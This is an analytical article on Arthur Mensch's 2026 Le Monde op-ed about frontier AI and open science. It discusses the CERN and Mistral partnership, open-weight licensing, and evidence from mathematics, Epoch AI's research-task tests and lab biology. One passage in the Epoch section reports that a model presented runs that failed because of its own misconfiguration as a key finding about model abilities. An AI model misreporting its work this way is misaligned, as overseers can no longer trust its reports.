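# Arthur Mensch's October 2026 op-ed in Le Monde on frontier AI models and open science

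## The op-ed, its author and the CERN announcement

On 15 October 2026 the French newspaper Le Monde published an op-ed by Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French artificial intelligence (AI) company Mistral. Mensch argued that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, are "now indispensable to scientific progress", and he criticised companies that keep their advances closed. On the same day Mistral and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, announced a partnership to develop AI models for science.

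In its press release, CERN said that the two organisations had signed a statement of intent. It quoted Enrica Porcari, the laboratory's chief information officer, and Johannes Brandstetter, Mistral's vice-president of AI for engineering. The release does not mention Mensch, rival AI companies or closed models. The partners announced the news during an AI summit in Dublin, according to *CERN en Mistral sluiten verbond in kunstmatige intelligentie*, a notice from Nikhef, the Dutch institute for particle physics. Separately from the op-ed, Mensch posted an essay on LinkedIn that day, "Build or surrender", on why Europe should build its own frontier models.

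### Mensch and Mistral

Mensch entered École polytechnique, the French engineering school, in 2011. He later worked at Google DeepMind's AI laboratory in Paris, and left to found Mistral in 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, two former Meta engineers, according to a short profile by Global Advisors. Mensch told Fortune (2025) that he kept "coding and doing science" for four or five months after founding Mistral, and that by March 2025 he spent most of his time on sales and product. He therefore writes about science and closed AI companies as a former researcher who now competes with those companies.

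He has also become a public figure in French technology policy. In May 2026 he testified before a National Assembly committee of inquiry into France's digital dependencies. Isabelle Rauch, who chaired the session, introduced Mistral as an exception in generative AI (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026). Abroad, *Arthur Mensch, el joven racionalista que quiere dar a Europa una IA* (Soufi, 2026) presented him as the leader of Europe's big technological bet against Silicon Valley. Mistral's valuation had reached €21 billion by September 2026.

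The company trains AI models and earns its money from businesses and public bodies that want to run AI under their own control. Much of its recent work has been on AI for engineering. In May 2026 it launched a package for manufacturers that combines its language models with physics simulation, and VentureBeat (2026) reported that Airbus had signed up across its aircraft, helicopter, defence and space divisions. Mistral AI (2026) also named BMW, which wants models for crash simulation, and ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-manufacturing machines, which wants help designing high-performance parts.

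Mistral acquired its simulation expertise largely by buying Emmi AI, an Austrian company. According to Mistral, Emmi had more than 30 researchers and engineers, and its models estimate in real time what conventional simulation takes days to compute. Collider physics differs greatly from car crashes, but both require models that learn from simulated physical events, and Brandstetter's job title suggests that the CERN project is closely related to Mistral's simulation business.

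By its chief executive's own account, Mistral was behind the leading American AI companies when the op-ed appeared. Six days earlier, Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026) had reported his prediction that Mistral would catch up with them within a few months.

### What CERN and Mistral agreed

CERN and Mistral intend to form a long-term partnership to develop what CERN calls "foundation models for scientific discovery". They will start with high-energy physics, the study of particles through very energetic collisions, and may later extend the work to other sciences. CERN contributes its knowledge of physics, scientific data and large-scale computing, and Mistral contributes its experience in training large models.

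The partners first aim to build a single model pre-trained on billions of simulated proton collisions at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), CERN's main accelerator. Currently, a chain of specialised algorithms reconstructs particles from the detectors' raw signals so that physicists can analyse them. The model would do several of these jobs at once, and would also flag unexpected signals and help evaluate designs for future detectors. The partners present it as the first foundation model for collider physics.

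CERN has practical reasons to want such a tool. It already stores about one exabyte (a million terabytes) of LHC data, and it expects an upgraded collider to produce ten times as many collisions from around 2030. Its AI strategy also lists energy, money and specialised staff as growing constraints on its work. CERN and Mistral were in contact almost a year, if not longer, before the agreement. On 23 October 2025 a Mistral employee gave a talk at the laboratory, announced in *Building a sovereign system with Mistral AI* (Thomas, 2025).

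Some reports call the project "Flare", including *CERN и Mistral разрабатывают специальную модель ИИ для изучения элементарных частиц* (2026), which the Israeli news site NEWSru.co.il published three days after the signing. CERN's release does not confirm that name. It uses "Large Physics Model" in English and the equivalent, "grand modèle de physique", in French. "Large Physics Model" is the safer name unless one of the partners publicly adopts "Flare".

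Reports also differ on what the model would learn from. Nikhef compared it to the language models behind ChatGPT and described a system that would take in measurements, analyses, publications and theory to help answer questions about physics. CERN's release mentions only simulated collisions as training material.

A statement of intent records what the parties plan to do. It normally comes before any contract, and either side can usually withdraw without owing the other anything. CERN issued an earlier one with the US government in April 2024, on large research facilities, scientific computing and open science, as CERN Courier's *US and CERN sign joint statement of intent* (2024) reported. Research Professional News' *Statement of intent covers large infrastructure, advanced computing and open science* described that document as non-binding. CERN's release does not specify the legal force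 of the statement with Mistral, but its wording is cautious throughout, calling the model an "ambition" and saying the partnership has the "potential" to serve other sciences. Boursorama's *Le Cern s'associe à Mistral pour développer une IA* (2026) reflected this caution in its opening sentence, reporting that the two had announced that they wanted to join forces.

The partners disclosed neither a budget nor a timeline, according to a Reuters report carried by Collins (2026) in *CERN and Mistral partner to build AI foundation models for physics*. The release refers to the partners' combined "capabilities and resources" but does not specify whose processors will train the model or who will pay for the electricity. These open questions are important for a laboratory that counts money and energy among its constraints.

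Ownership of the finished model is also unsettled. It could belong to CERN, Mistral or both, which would determine whether Mistral could build on it in products for its industrial customers.

The release also contains no promise to publish the model. Porcari came closest when she spoke of AI capabilities "that can serve the whole physics community and be shared", but she described only a possibility and did not specify what the partners would share, with whom or on what conditions. ICTjournal's *Le CERN et Mistral veulent créer un modèle d’IA* (2026) stayed close to her words, reporting that the capabilities could benefit physicists and be pooled, and Inside IT's *Cern und Mistral entwickeln Physik-KI* (2026) used similar wording. NEWSru.co.il went further, reporting that CERN stressed that the system should become a tool available to the entire scientific community. An open release would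 fit Mistral's description of itself as a builder of "open-weight models", but the partners have not announced one.

### The basic terms

A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A model can lose this label without getting any worse, because the label depends on how capable its competitors are. Distance from the frontier is often expressed in months. In September 2026 Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, put open models 4.4 months behind the best closed ones. In *La course aux modèles les plus puissants s'intensifie*, Baba Aissa (2026) called this figure a snapshot of one moment.

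A *foundation model* is a model that developers train once on a large body of data and then adapt to many tasks. Today's frontier models are foundation models, but a foundation model need not be near the frontier or even handle language. CERN's planned model, for example, would deal with proton collisions rather than language. The op-ed's claim about frontier models and the agreement signed on the same day therefore concern different kinds of AI, and success with the physics model would not by itself show that science needs frontier models.

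*Weights* are the numbers that a model learns in training. In a set of introductory slides, Schiex draws a single artificial neuron that receives the red, green and blue values of a colour, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a new number. Training consists of showing the model many examples and adjusting the weights until its answers are right. Weights are like the sliders on a sound engineer's mixing desk, whose positions determine what the audience hears. A colleague who copies every position onto an identical desk gets the same sound. Lausson (2026) reports in *Mistral Large 4 est disponible en poids ouverts* that Mistral Large 4, the company's biggest model in autumn 2026, has 1,000 billion parameters, almost all of them weights.

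The main difference between closed and open models is who holds the weights, because whoever holds them can run the model on their own computers and modify it.

- A *closed model* is one whose weights stay with the developer. Other people can use it only through the developer's service, if at all, much as a restaurant's guests can order a dish but never enter the kitchen. The restaurant can change the dish or take it off the menu.
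- An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download, under a licence that may restrict their use. The restaurant now sells its sauce in jars. Customers can take a jar home, add chilli and serve it whenever they like, but the label does not tell them how to make the sauce.
- An *open-source model* comes with its weights, its code and enough information about the training data for others to study and rebuild it, and anyone may use it for any purpose. Here the customer gets the jar and the full recipe, and may open a rival restaurant.

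People often use "open source" for both of the last two. Fortune, for example, wrote of Mistral's open-source strategy. *Mistral AI*, on the reference site systems-analysis.ru, recommends "open-weight" as the more precise word for the company, because Mistral publishes some models under permissive licences and others under narrower ones, and sells some only as a service. "Open" can also mean more than technical access. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Source and the future of European AI sovereignty* (2025), an account of a panel at a Paris technology fair, treats open-source AI as a matter of values and collaboration as well as code.

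*Open science* is the practice of making results, data, methods and tools available for others to check and reuse. For example, a chemist who tests a town's tap water for lead might publish her readings, sampling method and spreadsheet along with her conclusion. Residents then don't have to take her conclusion on trust, because a neighbour can redo the calculations and a second laboratory can repeat the test.

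A model can be open in some respects and not others. Mistral AI released Mistral Large 3 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and resell the model. The licence covers the weights but does not require the company to publish the training data, so a researcher may be free to run such a model without being able to rebuild it or check what it learned from.

Mistral announced Mistral Large 4 as an open-weight model, but outsiders could not download it until the company put the weights online on 29 October 2026, two weeks after the op-ed. Lausson reported the release as a promise kept.

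The same mixture arises when scientists use closed models. A biologist who uses one to select a promising protein can publish the protein, her measurements and every question she typed. Colleagues can then test the protein in their own laboratories, but they cannot repeat the selection if the developer has since changed or withdrawn that version of the model.

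## What Mensch argued in Le Monde

Only two fragments of the op-ed are available: the phrase "now indispensable to scientific progress" and the criticism of closed companies. The title and original French wording are unavailable. Neither fragment includes a company's name, a remark about CERN or a request to readers or governments.

According to franceinfo's *Solidifier des monopoles* (2026), Mensch had accused his American competitors OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, of "marketing of fear" four months earlier, when they sought regulation of the AI sector. He said their aim was simply to stop competitors from catching up. The two companies are plausible targets of the op-ed as well, but his complaint in June was about regulation, while in the op-ed he objects to secrecy. The two issues are separate, since a company can lobby for strict rules and still publish its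 models.

### The LinkedIn essay of the same day

"Build or surrender" appears to be a separate text from the op-ed. The fragments of the op-ed concern science, while *Mistral and DeepL CEOs push back on Europe quitting frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes "Build or surrender" as an essay about Europe's economy and its dependence on foreign suppliers. Mensch may have reused passages of one in the other, but only comparing the two full texts would settle that.

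Both texts criticise closed models. In the essay, Mensch argued that the owner of a closed model decides its price, its permitted uses and which versions stay available to everyone else. A university laboratory that rents a model faces the same terms as a bank. The passage therefore suggests how Mensch might explain the harm to science, but it is not evidence of what he wrote in Le Monde.

### The argument in four steps

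A claim about what science needs and a complaint about closed companies form an argument only if the reader adds something that connects them and leads to a conclusion. The most natural version of that argument has four steps.

1. Scientific progress now requires frontier models. *Stated by Mensch.*
2. The companies that build the leading models keep their advances closed. *Partly stated.* Mensch criticised companies that do this. The claim that they are the leading companies is an addition, and the argument needs it, because otherwise researchers could get an equally good model elsewhere.
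3. Closure harms science. *Supplied.* Mensch's criticism implies that closure does some harm, but the fragments do not specify what the harm is.
4. Science therefore needs frontier models that are open, and someone has to build them. *Supplied*, as the conclusion that best fits both fragments.

The word "advances" could mean at least three things. A company can withhold a model's weights, the methods it used to train the model, or discoveries its scientists made with it. Suppose a company trains a model that predicts how molecules bind to proteins and uses it to find 40 promising drug candidates. If the company publishes the weights, biologists elsewhere can run the model, but they still don't know how to train a better one or which 40 candidates the company found. If Mensch was complaining about secret methods or discoveries, publishing the weights would only partly address his complaint.

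### How the steps depend on each other

How much closed frontier models harm science depends on how much science needs them. If a model shortens a two-year chemistry project by a month, a laboratory without access finishes a month later, and the developer's secrecy does science very little harm. But if the model designs catalysts that no chemist would have found, a laboratory without access can no longer compete, and the company that controls access decides, in effect, who can do that kind of chemistry.

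On the stronger reading, whoever controls the models controls research. *Science, common goods and digital sovereignty: Towards a community-governed artificial intelligence*, a 2026 paper in the journal Infonomy, describes a similar problem. Scientists increasingly use large language models to bring existing knowledge together, and commercial owners run those models according to their own incentives. Owners can exert this control without denying anyone access. If a developer adjusts its model to give shorter, more confident summaries, thousands of researchers may read their field's literature differently.

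How far such control extends also depends on the number of suppliers. If five companies offer closed models of similar quality, a laboratory that loses access to one can switch to another. According to École Polytechnique's *Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral, acting as a big brother* (2026), Mensch told students in January 2026 that two entities would have excessive power to control thought if they owned the portals through which people get information. He was speaking about democracy. The same reasoning applies to research only if very few companies can build the models that scientists need, or if all of them impose similar terms.

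The weakest step in Mensch's argument is from the claim that science needs frontier models to the claim that it needs *open* ones. Neuroscientists depend on magnetic resonance scanners, whose manufacturers keep much of the design and software secret. Laboratories still buy the scanners, publish their settings and compare results, and nobody concludes that neuroscience needs an open-source scanner. Scientists can likewise pay to use a closed model through its developer's service. To justify the step, Mensch has to identify a harm that paid access would not remove.

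A closed model differs from a scanner in a way that supports Mensch's argument. The developer runs the model on its own computers and can change it overnight, while a scanner stays at the hospital that bought it and works the same way unless the hospital agrees to a change.

### What harm to science could mean

The harm could take several forms, each with its own remedy, so the amount of openness Mensch's argument requires depends on which form he had in mind.

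A historian might use a closed model to date 4,000 undated letters by their spelling and style. Once the developer retires the model, colleagues cannot repeat the work to check the results, as with the biologist's choice of protein. If the weights were open, the historian could keep a copy of the model for them to use. A developer could also solve this problem without releasing the weights, by promising to keep old versions running for ten years.

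It is harder to explain why the model dated a particular letter to 1780. It may have relied on the period's spelling, or its training data may have included a printed edition of that letter with the date. To find out, a colleague would need to know what was in the training data. The weights alone don't provide that information, so addressing this form of the complaint requires open-source models in the full sense.

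Access to closed models can be unequal, because a small college may be unable to afford a service that a wealthy university can, and a developer may not offer its service in every country. Open weights remove the subscription fee, but users still have to pay for computers to run the model. At one byte each, the parameters of Mistral Large 4 fill about a terabyte of memory, roughly 30 times what a laptop with 32 gigabytes has. The small college could download the model but have no computer able to run it. A discount on a closed model, or a public computing centre that runs an open one for everybody, might help the college more.

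A laboratory may spend years building its procedures around one model and come to depend on the model's owner. If the owner then doubles the price or forbids research on dangerous viruses, the laboratory must pay, stop or start again. Price and permitted uses are two of the terms that Mensch listed in the LinkedIn essay. Open weights offer protection here because nobody can raise the price of a copy already on the laboratory's own machines.

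That protection weakens if the laboratory needs a *frontier* model. A copy downloaded this year will keep working, but better models will overtake it. To stay at the frontier, the laboratory depends on a developer continuing to publish new open models. This dependence is milder, since the laboratory can always keep using the last release. But the more science needs the very best models, as Mensch insists it does, the less a single open release can help.

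Scientific knowledge normally accumulates because scientists build on each other's published methods. If a company discovers a better way to train models and keeps it secret, other groups have to spend money and computing time rediscovering it. This affects computer scientists first, and later other researchers, whose tools improve more slowly. The obvious remedy is a paper that explains the method. A company could publish one while keeping its model closed. It could also release the model's weights without explaining the method.

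### From harm to open models

Even if closure harms science in one of these ways, it doesn't follow that frontier models should be open. Someone who defends closure can argue that openness would do more harm. Anyone can download an open-weight model, including people who want to misuse it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. Training a frontier model is also expensive, and a company that gives one away may struggle to pay for the next. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that the benefits of openness to science outweigh these drawbacks.

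Mensch's other statements suggest how he would answer the worry about misuse. He played down apocalyptic risks from AI in remarks that Journal du Net reported six days before the op-ed, and his phrase "marketing of fear" shows the same attitude towards his rivals' warnings. But someone who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe can still worry that criminals will use an open model for fraud or hacking.

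The conclusion also depends on someone being able to build the models. Mistral is an obvious candidate, so Mensch, as its chief executive, clearly has an interest in the conclusion. That is a good reason to examine each premise closely, but it doesn't make any of them false. In the same October remarks, Mensch claimed a "technological leap" for Mistral, but the company still has to catch up and does not yet offer a frontier model in the strict sense.

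This is a problem for Mensch's argument. If scientists need the best model available, an open model several months behind the leaders isn't enough, and his remedy has to wait until an open developer catches up. But if such a model is good enough for most research, scientists can already use open ones, and what the closed companies are withholding isn't indispensable. Mensch could reply that the gap is harmless today but would become harmful if open developers gave up and it grew to several years. That is reasonable, but it is a warning about the future and a weaker claim than "now indispensable".

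The developer does not have to be a company, either. The "community-governed" AI in the subtitle of *Science, common goods and digital sovereignty* differs from what Mistral offers. A company that publishes its weights lets others use and change the finished model, but it still chooses the training data, which languages and fields to prioritize, and when to release the next model. Under community governance, scientists would also have a say in those decisions. CERN, one of the paper's keywords, is an example of shared control in another field, because its member states jointly fund and govern its accelerators. A reader could accept all of Mensch's premises and conclude that governments should build open models in the same way.

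### What Mensch told students in January 2026

Nine months before the op-ed, Mensch gave a more cautious account of AI's place in science. He told students at École polytechnique, his old school, that Mistral believed in using AI to push the boundaries in every area of science. "We need to equip ourselves with AI to make discoveries more quickly," he said. But he also described "a whole range of sciences where, objectively, AI has a minor role to play", École polytechnique reported.

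In January, the benefit Mensch described was mainly speed, which implies that scientists could do the same work without AI, but more slowly. In October, he called frontier models indispensable, which suggests that some scientific progress would not happen without them. He had also made an explicit exception in January for sciences in which AI matters little, but his October phrase refers to "scientific progress" as a whole, with no exception.

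His account of how AI would come to serve science also differed. He said developers did not yet know how to build systems that understand the physics of materials or biotechnology. To make models for materials science or quantum physics, they would have to search for data, find simulators and set up an environment for testing and strengthening the system, all of which would take a great deal of human thought. This is a plan for specialised models, built one field at a time with help from experts in each.

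The CERN agreement follows that plan closely, since it pairs Mistral with a laboratory that has the simulators and the physicists. Mensch's January remarks are therefore a better guide to the partnership than the op-ed's phrase about frontier models.

The two statements can be reconciled. Microscopes are indispensable to scientific progress even though economists never use them, because biology and medicine would stall without them and other fields build on results from biology and medicine. Mensch may mean that frontier models are indispensable in the same way, because some sciences cannot advance without them even if others hardly need them. He may also have changed his mind, since a model that played a minor role in some field in January could have become much more useful there by October. A newspaper op-ed also leaves less room for exceptions than a long conversation with students.

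Mensch did not claim that AI is enough by itself. He told the students that engineers now have a powerful general solution and that the real difficulty is identifying which problems to solve. He advised them to learn to work without AI so that they would understand how the system works. He also rejected what he called the "technosolutionism" of the western United States, the belief that generative AI can solve all the world's problems, and said that AI tends to make global warming worse.

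If the exceptions Mensch made in January still hold, his argument applies to fewer sciences. Scientists in fields where AI plays a minor role lose little when a company keeps its model to itself, so closure would seriously harm only the fields that depend on frontier models. Mensch did not say which sciences were exceptions.

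## Are frontier models indispensable to scientific progress?

Someone who calls frontier models "indispensable" to science could be making any of three claims.

- The models are *useful*. A chemist who asks one to fix her code saves an afternoon.
- They make science *faster*. The chemist finds a new catalyst this year, when on her own she would have found it next year.
- Science would *stall* without them. Neither she nor anyone else would have found the catalyst.

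Only the claim about stalling fits the ordinary meaning of "indispensable". A dishwasher saves time, but people can wash dishes without one. The stalling claim is also the hardest to test, since nobody can wait forever to see whether chemists would have succeeded without the models.

A time limit makes indispensability testable. For any result, one can ask whether scientists would have reached it within ten years without the model. Ten years is longer than a doctorate or almost any research grant, so a scientist can't wait that long for a result she needs. A different limit would change some answers, but without any limit one couldn't tell a long delay from a stall.

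"Without the model" could also mean two things: that a mathematician has no AI at all, or that she has an open-weight model a few months behind the best. If people would have needed fifty years on their own, AI was indispensable to the result. But a *frontier* model was indispensable only if weaker models, and their successors over the next ten years, would also have failed. Mensch's claim is about frontier models, so he needs both conditions to hold.

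### Mathematics

Mathematics provides the best evidence for Mensch, and much of it was already public when he wrote.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about points on a flat surface, such as a sheet of paper. Erdős conjectured that, however the points are arranged, the number of pairs exactly one centimetre apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The model showed that it can grow faster than he thought. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, cited the result in *About FrontierMath* as proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematical research.

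By July, Anthropic's model Fable had helped to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which had been open since 1939. The conjecture concerns maps that take a point's coordinates and compute new ones using only addition and multiplication. It says that every such map that passes a certain simple test can be undone by another map of the same kind. The counterexample is in three dimensions, and it also settles the question for every higher dimension. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that it is extremely quick to verify but that brute force would be highly unlikely to find it.

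On 6 October, nine days before the op-ed, OpenAI released 372 results at once. They included new algorithms for multiplying whole numbers and for computing the Fourier transform, which splits a signal such as a sound into its frequencies. The best previously known methods for both needed about *n* log *n* steps, where *n* is the length of the input. Mathematicians had suspected since 1971 that this was the limit for multiplication, but they didn't find a method that fast until 2019. OpenAI's algorithms need very slightly fewer steps.

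The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, did not expect anyone to use the new Fourier algorithm in practice soon because the improvement is so small. He knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do many new things with them, some of practical value.

The age of each problem gives a rough estimate of the chance that people would have solved it by 2036 without AI. If the present is an ordinary moment in the time a problem stays open, neither near the start nor near the end, then a problem that has been open for *t* years has a chance of *s* / (*t* + *s*) of being solved in the next *s* years. Erdős's conjecture was 80 years old, so this gives a chance of 10/90, or about 11%, of a solution within ten years.

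| Problem | Year posed | Settled with AI | Chance that people alone would have settled it within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's unit distances | 1946 | May 2026 | 11% |
| Jacobian conjecture, three or more dimensions | 1939 | July 2026 | 10% |
| Is *n* log *n* the limit for multiplication? | 1971 | October 2026 | 15% |
| Local smoothing | 1991 | October 2026 | 22% |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | November 2026 | 6% |

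The last two results came after the op-ed. On 18 October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus. Their proof also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room a needle needs to turn around. The rule probably underestimates what people could do here, because it ignores recent progress by human mathematicians, who had settled Kakeya in three dimensions in 2025. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) recounts that Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, settled the Riemann hypothesis, a question about how the prime numbers are spread out, on 20 November.

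These five are famous successes, so they may not be representative. djbinder therefore took the 100 open problems mentioned most often in mathematical papers and counted how many had been solved. Thirty-two were solved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. At that earlier pace, mathematicians would have solved fewer than ten of the 32 in a decade. Even at the pace of their best single year, when they solved four, the 32 would have taken eight years. Assuming mathematicians would have continued at their usual pace, AI passes the ten-year test for at least two thirds of these problems.

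Specialists' reactions support the same conclusion. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of responses to the October release, Tim Santens wrote that he had thought a result called "Quasi-Riemann" was "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer's response was more ambiguous. He recognised one of his favourite tricks in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that, he wrote, "could not be farther apart". The trick came from human mathematicians, so somebody might eventually have applied it to those problems. But that person would have had to know the trick and both problems, or two people would have had to get lucky separately.

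Even so, mathematicians did not need AI to keep making progress. Quanta Magazine (2026) reported that 111 problems on a list of Erdős's questions went from "open" to "solved" between January 2024 and August 2025, though some of the solutions were older and had only just come to light. AI also does not solve most of the problems people give it. According to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), OpenAI posed about 4,000 open problems to its model to get the 372 results, and claimed a full solution for 63% of those results. That is about 230 problems, or 6% of the problems it posed.

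So mathematics would not stall without AI, but many of its hardest problems would probably have stayed open for another decade or more. Leech and colleagues estimate that each result costs roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing, so it is also hard to see why a mathematician would work without AI.

### Epoch AI's test of research work

Mathematicians had long since formulated a precise question for each of these problems. In most research, the work also includes choosing the question, deciding what to measure, and noticing when a measurement has gone wrong.

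Epoch AI tested such skills by giving models its own employees' work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that six models attempted 11 tasks in the first round, which included designing research projects, writing short research reports and studying AI data centres. Each model received a workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would. It had one attempt and no human help. Epoch graded the work against the requirements it would apply to an employee, and the two best models met 65% of them.

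A mistake from that round shows what the missing 35% can contain. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, had to run a small pilot experiment on other AI models. It set the limit on how much text they could produce too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A human researcher might also set the limit too low, but a good one would look at the empty answers and wonder what had happened.

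Epoch published a second round in November, a month after the op-ed. Kelly Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that, once again, none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two score about the same on Epoch's general index of AI capability. Two Claude models did as well as a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. In the research tasks, though, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble identifying the main findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

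These results don't refute Mensch. Epoch asked whether a model can replace a researcher, which is a much higher bar than whether a researcher needs the model. Epoch's research is also desk work about AI, and the scores might not be the same in geology or history.

But the results do limit how far we can generalize from the mathematical evidence. On these tasks, the best models produced drafts that a competent employee could have written without them, often better. A draft that meets 82% of the requirements may save that employee a day. That makes the model useful and probably speeds up the work, but it is a much smaller contribution than a proof that people had failed to find for 80 years.

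### From proofs to laboratory experiments

Another advantage mathematics has over most sciences is that a computer can check the answer. Lean, a programming language for proofs, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before. A model can therefore make thousands of attempts and keep only the proofs that Lean accepts, without a person reading any of them. Of OpenAI's 372 October results, 42% came with a complete Lean proof.

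Proofs are possible even in theoretical physics. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*, reported that physicists appointed by OpenAI affirmed the computer-checked version of its proof about Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind the strong and weak nuclear forces. But a biologist who wants to know whether a new protein will stick to a virus can't find out with a proof checker and has to make the protein and test it.

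In 2026, Anthropic asked two Claude models to design *binders*, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target, as many drugs do. The models worked on 15 targets, and two outside firms made and tested the designs. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* reports that 354 of 1,320 designs bound and that the models found at least one binder for 14 of the 15 targets.

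That is a success rate of 27%. Anthropic says 10 to 15% is typical, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*. A laboratory has to make and test about eight designs to get one binder at the typical rate, and fewer than four at Claude's. In one comparison, Claude's best design also bound more than eleven times as tightly as the winning entry from an earlier design competition, which Anthropic had remade and tested alongside Claude's designs.

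However, none of this shows that biology would stall under the ten-year test. According to The Next Web, protein engineers have typically needed months to design a binder for one target. At that pace, a few teams could have worked through all 15 targets in a few years. Claude made the design much faster, but the laboratory work still took weeks. Researchers then have to find out whether a drug based on the binder is safe and works in patients, which usually takes years, and a better first design shortens only part of that.

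Claude designed the proteins by running specialised protein-design models, all of them open-source. Adaptyv Bio, one of the firms that tested the designs, says such projects need a general model to plan the work, specialised models to design the molecules, and an automated laboratory to test them, all working together. Claude, the frontier model, did the planning. Anthropic argued that the use of open-source tools puts such projects within reach of any laboratory, but a laboratory that wants to repeat the project still needs a planner as good as Claude. OpenAI has since had GPT-6.2 design protein shapes as well. *OpenAI protein designs cross a threshold from prompt to lab* (Linford, 2026) reports that 35 of the 322 resulting proteins, about 11%, bound their targets. The two companies' rates are directly comparable only if the targets were equally hard.

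In a second 2026 study, *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*, Takahara, Nishio and colleagues let language models run equipment that deposits thin films of lithium cobalt oxide, a battery material. The models chose the conditions for each experiment, looked at the measurements and revised a written explanation of what was happening. After 18 experiments, they had made highly crystalline films and found that crystals form abruptly above a certain temperature and grow best between 650 and 690 °C.

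The system's autonomy is impressive, but a doctoral student with the same equipment could also vary the temperature 18 times and would very likely find the same range within a few months. The models' explanation is more interesting than the films, but also harder to trust. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of such systems, points out that an experiment shows whether something happened but doesn't test the model's explanation of why. If the films crystallise at 650 °C, the temperature itself may be the cause, or the chamber may hold less water vapour at that temperature. Finding out which requires a different experiment.

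Claims from automated laboratories can also need correcting long after they are made. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic materials, published results in 2023 that became a standard example of automated discovery. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the researchers revised their claims about how new the materials were and how well the syntheses had worked. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) notes that a wrong command to a laboratory robot can break equipment or use up scarce material, whereas a wrong step in a proof wastes only some computing time.

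Many experiments still depend on manual work, which even perfect advice from a model can't replace. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Shen Zhou Hong and Kleinman, 2026) randomly assigned 153 beginners to do biology procedures with or without language models. It estimated that the models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62, so they may not have helped at all. The trial took place in summer 2025 and today's models are far better, so a repeat might well find a larger effect.

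The mathematical results therefore don't transfer directly to laboratory science. Frontier models have so far sped up particular steps of laboratory work, but they often can't speed up the slowest ones.

### How CERN's model would work

Particle physics is somewhere between the two. Its experiments are enormous and slow, but its data are digital, and physicists can simulate collisions in great detail. CERN's planned model would work on the stage between the detector and the physicist, which CERN calls reconstruction. In simplified form, reconstruction goes like this:

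1. Two protons collide in the middle of a detector, which has layers like an onion. New particles fly outwards, and the electrically charged ones leave small signals, called hits, in the inner layers.
2. One algorithm joins the hits into tracks, like a child joining dots. A magnet bends the tracks, and a tighter bend means a lower momentum.
3. Another algorithm follows the tracks back to where they began. This matters because many pairs of protons collide at almost the same moment.
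4. Further out, most particles stop in blocks of dense material that measure their energy. An algorithm groups neighbouring signals there into clusters, ideally one for each particle.
5. The next algorithm matches tracks with clusters to identify the particles. An electron leaves a track that ends in a cluster. A photon, which has no charge, leaves a cluster without a track. A muon leaves a track that continues through everything to the outermost layer.
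6. A further algorithm gathers sprays of particles into *jets*. Each jet usually comes from a single quark or gluon, and yet another algorithm estimates which kind.

Only then can physicists ask whether the collision contained, say, a Higgs boson.

The weakness of a chain is that each algorithm passes on its conclusion and drops most of the evidence. Suppose the second step discards a faint hit as noise. If the hit came from an electron, the fifth step may find a cluster without a track and classify it as a photon. The discarded hit is no longer available to correct the error.

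A single model could learn to do the whole reconstruction, from hits to particles. It would learn from simulated collisions, because the program that generates them records which particles it made and which hits each one left. CERN has not published a design, but *Foundation Models for High Energy Physics*, an April 2026 lecture (Moneta, 2026), lists some of the known ways to train such a model. Developers can train the model to identify the particles, or they can hide part of a collision and train it to fill in what is missing. After billions of examples, the model has an internal summary of what collisions look like, which developers can adapt to different tasks with a little extra training.

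For reconstruction and identification, the extra training teaches the model to turn its summary into a list of particles. To flag unexpected signals, the model could score how badly each collision fits the usual patterns, and physicists would look at the worst fits. To evaluate a future detector, physicists could simulate one with, for example, two fewer layers and see how much worse the model gets at finding the particles.

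This is attractive because an exabyte of data is already stored and the number of collisions will rise tenfold. Part of the increase will come from more collisions happening at the same time, which makes it much harder to connect the hits into tracks. If three layers have ten hits each, there are 1,000 ways to pick one hit from each layer, and with 100 hits each there are a million. Real algorithms rule out most combinations early, but the problem still grows faster than the number of hits.

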